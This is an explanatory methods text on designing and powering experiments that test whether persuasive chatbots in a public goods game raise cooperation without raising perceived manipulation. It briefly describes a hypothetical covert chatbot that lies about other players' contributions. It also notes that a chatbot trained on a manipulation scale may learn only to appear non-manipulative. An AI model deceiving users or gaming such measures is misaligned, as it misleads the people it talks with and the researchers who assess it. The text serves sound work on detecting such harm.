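Rauchfleisch and Jungherr preregistered equivalence margins of 3.7 points for attitudes, 5.2 for warmth towards the chatbot and 0.4 for perceived manipulation. The AI label's estimated effect on perceived manipulation was 0.05 points, with a 90% interval from −0.13 to 0.22. That interval lies within the 0.4-point margin, so the effect passed the equivalence test. They also reported the smallest margin at which it would have passed, 0.22, so readers who prefer a stricter margin can tell that the result holds at 0.3 but not at 0.2.

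They ran 4,000 simulations to check that 1,500 people would be enough. In each one, they generated artificial data with a known effect and ran the planned analysis. The share of simulations in which a test reaches the right answer is its *power*. Every test of a simple difference had at least 91% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The equivalence test for attitudes had 89.4% power if the label had no effect.

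People who discuss the same policy may give similar answers. The analysis therefore included a *random intercept* for each of the 60 issues, which lets each issue have its own average. These averages varied quite a bit for attitudes (a standard deviation of 2.6 points) but hardly at all for perceived manipulation (0.07). A random intercept doesn't let the effect of a disclosure differ between issues. Researchers who want to generalise to new issues should also include a random slope, which does. In a public goods game where players respond to one another, answers may be similar within a group, so each group needs its own random intercept.

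They also used the Holm correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when researchers run several related tests. Suppose four such tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04. Researchers compare the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and finally 0.05, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.004 and 0.015 pass, but 0.03 is above 0.025, so the last two results don't count as significant.

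### How to justify a margin

The 3.7-point margin was about 0.15 standard deviations of the attitude scores in a pilot, and the 0.4 margin is about 0.24 standard deviations of the manipulation item. A margin's size relative to the spread of people's answers isn't a reason to accept a harm smaller than the margin.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, describes better ways to set an equivalence margin. One is to find out how large a change people notice. In a study it cites, people who said their mood had changed "a little" had scores that moved by 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point mood questionnaire. Another is to weigh costs against benefits, as when researchers calculate how many accidents a training course must prevent to pay for itself. The chapter also recommends setting margins in the scale's own points, because converting from standard deviations adds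 error.

The effect of the intent disclosure is a useful benchmark for setting the margin on perceived manipulation. Schumi and Wittes describe how drug researchers set margins by taking the cautious end of an earlier effect's interval and allowing only a fraction of it. Here the cautious end is 0.41 points, and half of that is about 0.2. By this reasoning, a margin of 0.4 is lenient for a safety claim, because it permits a rise nearly as large as the disclosure may have caused. The comparison is rough, since the disclosure may have raised scores by informing people rather than by harming them.

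An average can hide a badly affected minority. A rise of 0.4 in the average could mean that one player in ten went from 2 to 6 while nobody else changed. Researchers may therefore want a separate margin for the share of players who score 5 or more.

Schumi and Wittes mention asking patients how much benefit they would give up for a treatment with fewer side effects, though they doubt regulators would accept the answers alone. Experimenters could similarly ask people from the same panel how much extra pressure or suspicion they would accept for a given gain to the group. Players experience the pressure and suspicion, so their views deserve more weight than the researchers' convenience.

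Whatever the grounds for the margin, researchers must fix it before seeing the data, since otherwise they can choose one just beyond the interval they got. They should also use the same comparison group in each study. If a company shows only that each new version of its chatbot is less than 0.4 points worse than the last, three updates could make the chatbot almost 1.2 points worse. Schumi and Wittes call the equivalent problem with drugs "biocreep".

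### Working out the sample size

For a non-inferiority test with two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (standard deviation / margin)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.645 for a 5% chance of wrongly passing a harmful chatbot, and *z*₂ is 1.282 for 90% power. With a standard deviation of 1.7, a margin of 0.4 and no true difference,

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (1.7 / 0.4)² ≈ 310

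An equivalence test needs more participants because it can fail if the estimate is either too high or too low. To keep the total chance of failure at 10%, researchers can allow only 5% on each side, which raises *z*₂ to 1.645 and *n* to about 390.

Both figures assume that the chatbot has no effect at all on perceived manipulation. That is optimistic, and small departures from it are expensive.

| Margin | True rise in perceived manipulation | Players per group for non-inferiority |
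|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 310 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 550 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1,238 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1,238 |

If the true rise is 0.1 points, the formula uses the 0.3-point gap between that rise and the margin instead of the margin itself. Drug trials commonly use a one-sided error rate of 2.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the required sample size from 310 to 380.

### A careless study can look safe

Sloppy work usually makes a treatment's effect harder to detect, so in a non-inferiority test it can make a harmful treatment look safe. Suppose the chatbot really raises perceived manipulation by 0.5 points, but 30% of players in both groups click at random. The expected difference between the groups shrinks to 0.35 points, which is inside the margin.

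Screening participants helps if it happens before random assignment, because removing people afterwards could make the groups differ. Before assignment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr removed 56 people who gave incoherent answers to an opening question and 53 who failed both attention checks.

Missing answers can also bias the result. Suppose 8% of the open chatbot's players leave before rating it. If their ratings would have averaged 5 and the other players' ratings averaged 2.7, the true average is 0.18 points higher than the recorded one, which is almost half the margin. Researchers should repeat the test with pessimistic guesses for the missing answers and report how pessimistic the guesses must be before the chatbot fails the test.

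A preregistration should also state which participants the analysis will include. Some statisticians prefer to test non-inferiority only among people who received the treatment as planned, because participants who ignored the chatbot make the groups look alike. But excluding them undoes the random assignment. Schumi and Wittes favour analysing everyone in their assigned group and running the trial well, and note that American and European drug regulators want to see both analyses. A preregistration can require the chatbot to pass the non-inferiority test in both.

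The best protection against mistaking an insensitive measure for evidence of safety is to include a group in which the measure should detect harm. Medical researchers call a trial's ability to detect a real effect *assay sensitivity*. If players' answers don't differ between the covert chatbot and a neutral one, the open chatbot's good score on the same question is weak evidence that it is safe.

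### Claiming a gain without harm

To conclude that cooperation rose and no safety outcome worsened beyond its margin, researchers need every test to pass. With one cooperation outcome and three safety outcomes, there are four tests.

The four tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the joint claim requires all of them to pass. If that claim is false, at least one part of it is false, and the test of that part wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. All four tests therefore pass together at most 5% of the time. Corrections such as Holm's are for cases where success on any one of several outcomes would be enough.

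Requiring a study to pass every test reduces its power. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the example of two independent outcomes, each tested with 80% power, where the chance of showing both effects is 64%. Four independent tests with 90% power each would all pass about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), even when the chatbot works and does no harm. The chance of passing them all is higher if the outcomes are positively correlated.

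Loosening each test to compensate would defeat the purpose, and the FDA rejects it. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a better solution used at Spotify, which is to divide the acceptable chance of missing a good product by the number of tests. For 90% power overall, each of the four tests may miss a good product only 2.5% of the time, so it needs 97.5% power. This raises *z*₂ in the formula from 1.282 to 1.96, and the manipulation test then needs 470 players per group instead of 310. The method works however the outcomes are correlated.

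Each extra safety outcome makes the joint claim harder to establish. With ten independent outcomes at 80% power each, all ten would pass less than 11% of the time. Researchers should therefore limit the joint claim to the few harms that would change their verdict and report the rest separately.

Under Spotify's full rule, a change also fails if any outcome gets statistically significantly worse, even by less than its margin. In a very large persuasion study, a chatbot would fail this rule for a trivial rise in irritation. Reporting the rise beside the claim seems enough, if the margin was strict to begin with.

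### Why not a single score?

Researchers could instead use one composite score that adds points for cooperation and subtracts points for manipulation. A single score needs only one test, so it takes fewer participants. But a gain in cooperation can offset an increase in manipulation, which hides the harm.

Suppose a chatbot raises contributions by 4 tokens, or 0.56 standard deviations, and perceived manipulation by 0.62 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. If both outcomes have equal weight, the composite improves by (0.56 − 0.36) / 2, or 0.10 standard deviations. With enough players, that improvement would be statistically significant and count as a success, even though the rise in perceived manipulation is well above a 0.4-point margin. The FDA warns that a composite in medicine can likewise improve while its most important component gets worse.

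Choosing the weights is also a moral judgement. Equal weights in standard deviations imply that 4.2 extra tokens make up for one extra point of perceived manipulation, which few researchers would state as a principle. As defenders of composites can point out, the joint claim contains a trade-off too, since it treats a harm just inside the margin as acceptable and one just outside it as decisive, however large the benefit. But readers can see each margin and dispute it.

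Both approaches use averages, so neither shows whether the players who gave more were the same ones who felt manipulated. Researchers can add a person-level measure, such as the share of players who both contributed more than they had planned and scored 5 or higher for perceived manipulation.

### Checking the questionnaires first

Researchers should validate their questionnaires before the main study, on different people, because a margin on a poor scale doesn't protect anyone. If they used the main study's data instead, they could pick the items that make their chatbot look best.

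Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, describe in full how they developed a scale to measure how far people think an AI shares their values. They collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires and reduced them to 274, then to 106 after seven experts rated each item's relevance. About 600 people used the 106 items to rate an AI in one of six scenarios. An *exploratory factor analysis*, which finds items that people answer in similar ways, produced 15 items in two groups, one about whether the AI understands the user and one about whether its actions fit the user's values. The researchers then tested that structure on 259 new people with a *confirmatory factor analysis* and removed two items, leaving 13.

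They also tested whether scores differed between groups that should differ. People who watched a self-driving car make a careful turn rated its actions 0.81 standard deviations higher than people who watched it make a risky one. A manipulation scale needs the same kind of test. The test should include a chatbot that manipulates politely, because a scale that detects only obvious guilt trips would miss the covert chatbot.

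Hegemann and colleagues warn that an AI trained to raise its score on their scale may learn only to appear understanding. A company that trains a chatbot to get low manipulation scores would have to validate the scale again, because the chatbot may likewise learn only to appear non-manipulative.

#### Do scores mean the same in every group?

A comparison of averages assumes that players who feel equally manipulated give the same answers in every group, a property called *measurement invariance*. This assumption can easily fail when one group has read a disclosure. Suppose one item on a three-item scale is "The chatbot was trying to influence me." Informed players agree with it because they have just read that it is true. If their answers to that item rise by 1.2 points and the other two don't change, the scale's average rises by 0.4, which is the entire margin.

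With several items, researchers can test for this by fitting a model that gives each item a *loading* (how strongly it reflects the underlying feeling) and an *intercept* (the expected answer at a given baseline level of that feeling). Comparing group averages requires each item's loading and intercept to be the same in every group. If one item's intercept differs, researchers can let it vary between groups in the model and report whether the conclusion changes.

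With only a single item, researchers cannot test whether the groups use the scale in the same way. They can instead ask players in every group to rate the same short transcript of someone else's conversation. If players given the disclosure rate that transcript as more manipulative than other players do, the disclosure has probably changed how they use the scale.

### Measuring a mechanism does not establish it

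Researchers often want to know both whether a chatbot worked and why. They might measure players' understanding of the game as a *mediator*, a step through which the chatbot affects contributions. Suppose the open chatbot raises understanding by 1 point, and within each group a player with 1 more point contributes 1.5 more tokens. These results would not by themselves show that understanding produced 1.5 tokens of the 2-token gain.

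The researchers randomised the chatbot but not how well players understood the game. Attentive players may understand the game better and also take more interest in the group, in which case improving someone's understanding might not change their contribution. Measuring understanding before players contribute rules out that contributing improved it, but not that attentiveness affects both understanding and contributions. A better test would randomly vary whether the chatbot explains how earnings work and keep the rest of its case the same. Even then, the explanation might affect contributions by making the chatbot seem honest, rather than by improving understanding.

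Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's exploratory analysis of memory shows how much such claims depend on assumptions. Being in the intent-disclosure group reduced persuasion by 6.66 points and raised correct recall of a disclosure by 77.7 percentage points. Dividing 6.66 by 0.777 gives an estimated reduction of 8.57 points among people who recalled the disclosure because they had seen it. The calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who couldn't recall it at the end, but it could easily have made someone wary throughout the chat even if they later forgot it.

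### A preregistration template

In the two-chatbot example, disclosure raises perceived manipulation. If researchers compared each chatbot with a neutral one, the honest chatbot could therefore fail while the dishonest chatbot passed.

One solution is to compare the open chatbot with a page of accurate facts that carries the same disclosure. Both groups then know that someone wants them to contribute, so any remaining difference comes from the chatbot. Researchers should also include an outcome that can reveal the covert chatbot's deception even if nobody suspects it. Players' guesses about the others' contributions are suitable, because the covert chatbot lies about those contributions.

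In this template, the standard deviations for perceived manipulation and contributions come from earlier experiments. The other planning figures are illustrative, and researchers should replace them with results from a pilot.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Groups | Neutral chatbot, disclosed page of facts, open chatbot, covert chatbot |
| Main claim | The open chatbot raises contributions, and no safety outcome worsens beyond its margin |
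| Benefit | Tokens contributed, open against neutral chatbot; superiority, two-sided 5% |
| Perceived manipulation | One item (1–7), open chatbot against disclosed page; non-inferiority, margin 0.4 points |
| Accuracy | Gap between a player's guess of the others' average contribution and the true average, open against neutral chatbot; non-inferiority, margin 1 token |
| Freedom to disagree | Share who know that refusing or leaving carries no penalty, open against neutral chatbot; non-inferiority, margin 5 percentage points |
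| Sample | 500 complete responses per group, and about 2,180 people recruited to allow for 8% dropout |
| Exclusions | Attention checks before random assignment only |
| Analysis | Everyone in their assigned group, adjusting contributions for what players had planned to give; repeat among those who chatted as intended, and with pessimistic guesses for missing answers |
| Multiple testing | No correction within the main claim; Holm for secondary comparisons |
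| Check on the measures | The covert chatbot must worsen accuracy by more than 1 token |
| Exploratory | Claims checked, objections in transcripts, anger and possible mechanisms |

The freedom test determines the sample size because it requires the most players. If 95% of the neutral chatbot's players know that they can refuse, the test requires 494 players per group for 97.5% power. The perceived manipulation test requires 470 per group, the accuracy test requires 416 (assuming a standard deviation of 4 tokens), and detecting a contribution gain of 2 tokens requires 390. Using the stricter manipulation margin of 0.2 would require almost 1,900 per group.

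The preregistration should also state what the researchers will conclude from each possible result.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| All four tests pass | The main claim holds; report any rise in harm inside a margin |
| The 90% interval for a safety outcome lies entirely beyond its margin | The open chatbot does unacceptable harm, however large the gain |
| The 95% interval for the gain lies entirely below 1 token | The open chatbot does too little good to justify using it |
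| A safety interval includes its margin | Inconclusive; the researchers may not call the chatbot safe |
| The covert chatbot doesn't clearly worsen accuracy | The accuracy measure or the lies were too weak, so the open chatbot's pass on accuracy doesn't count |
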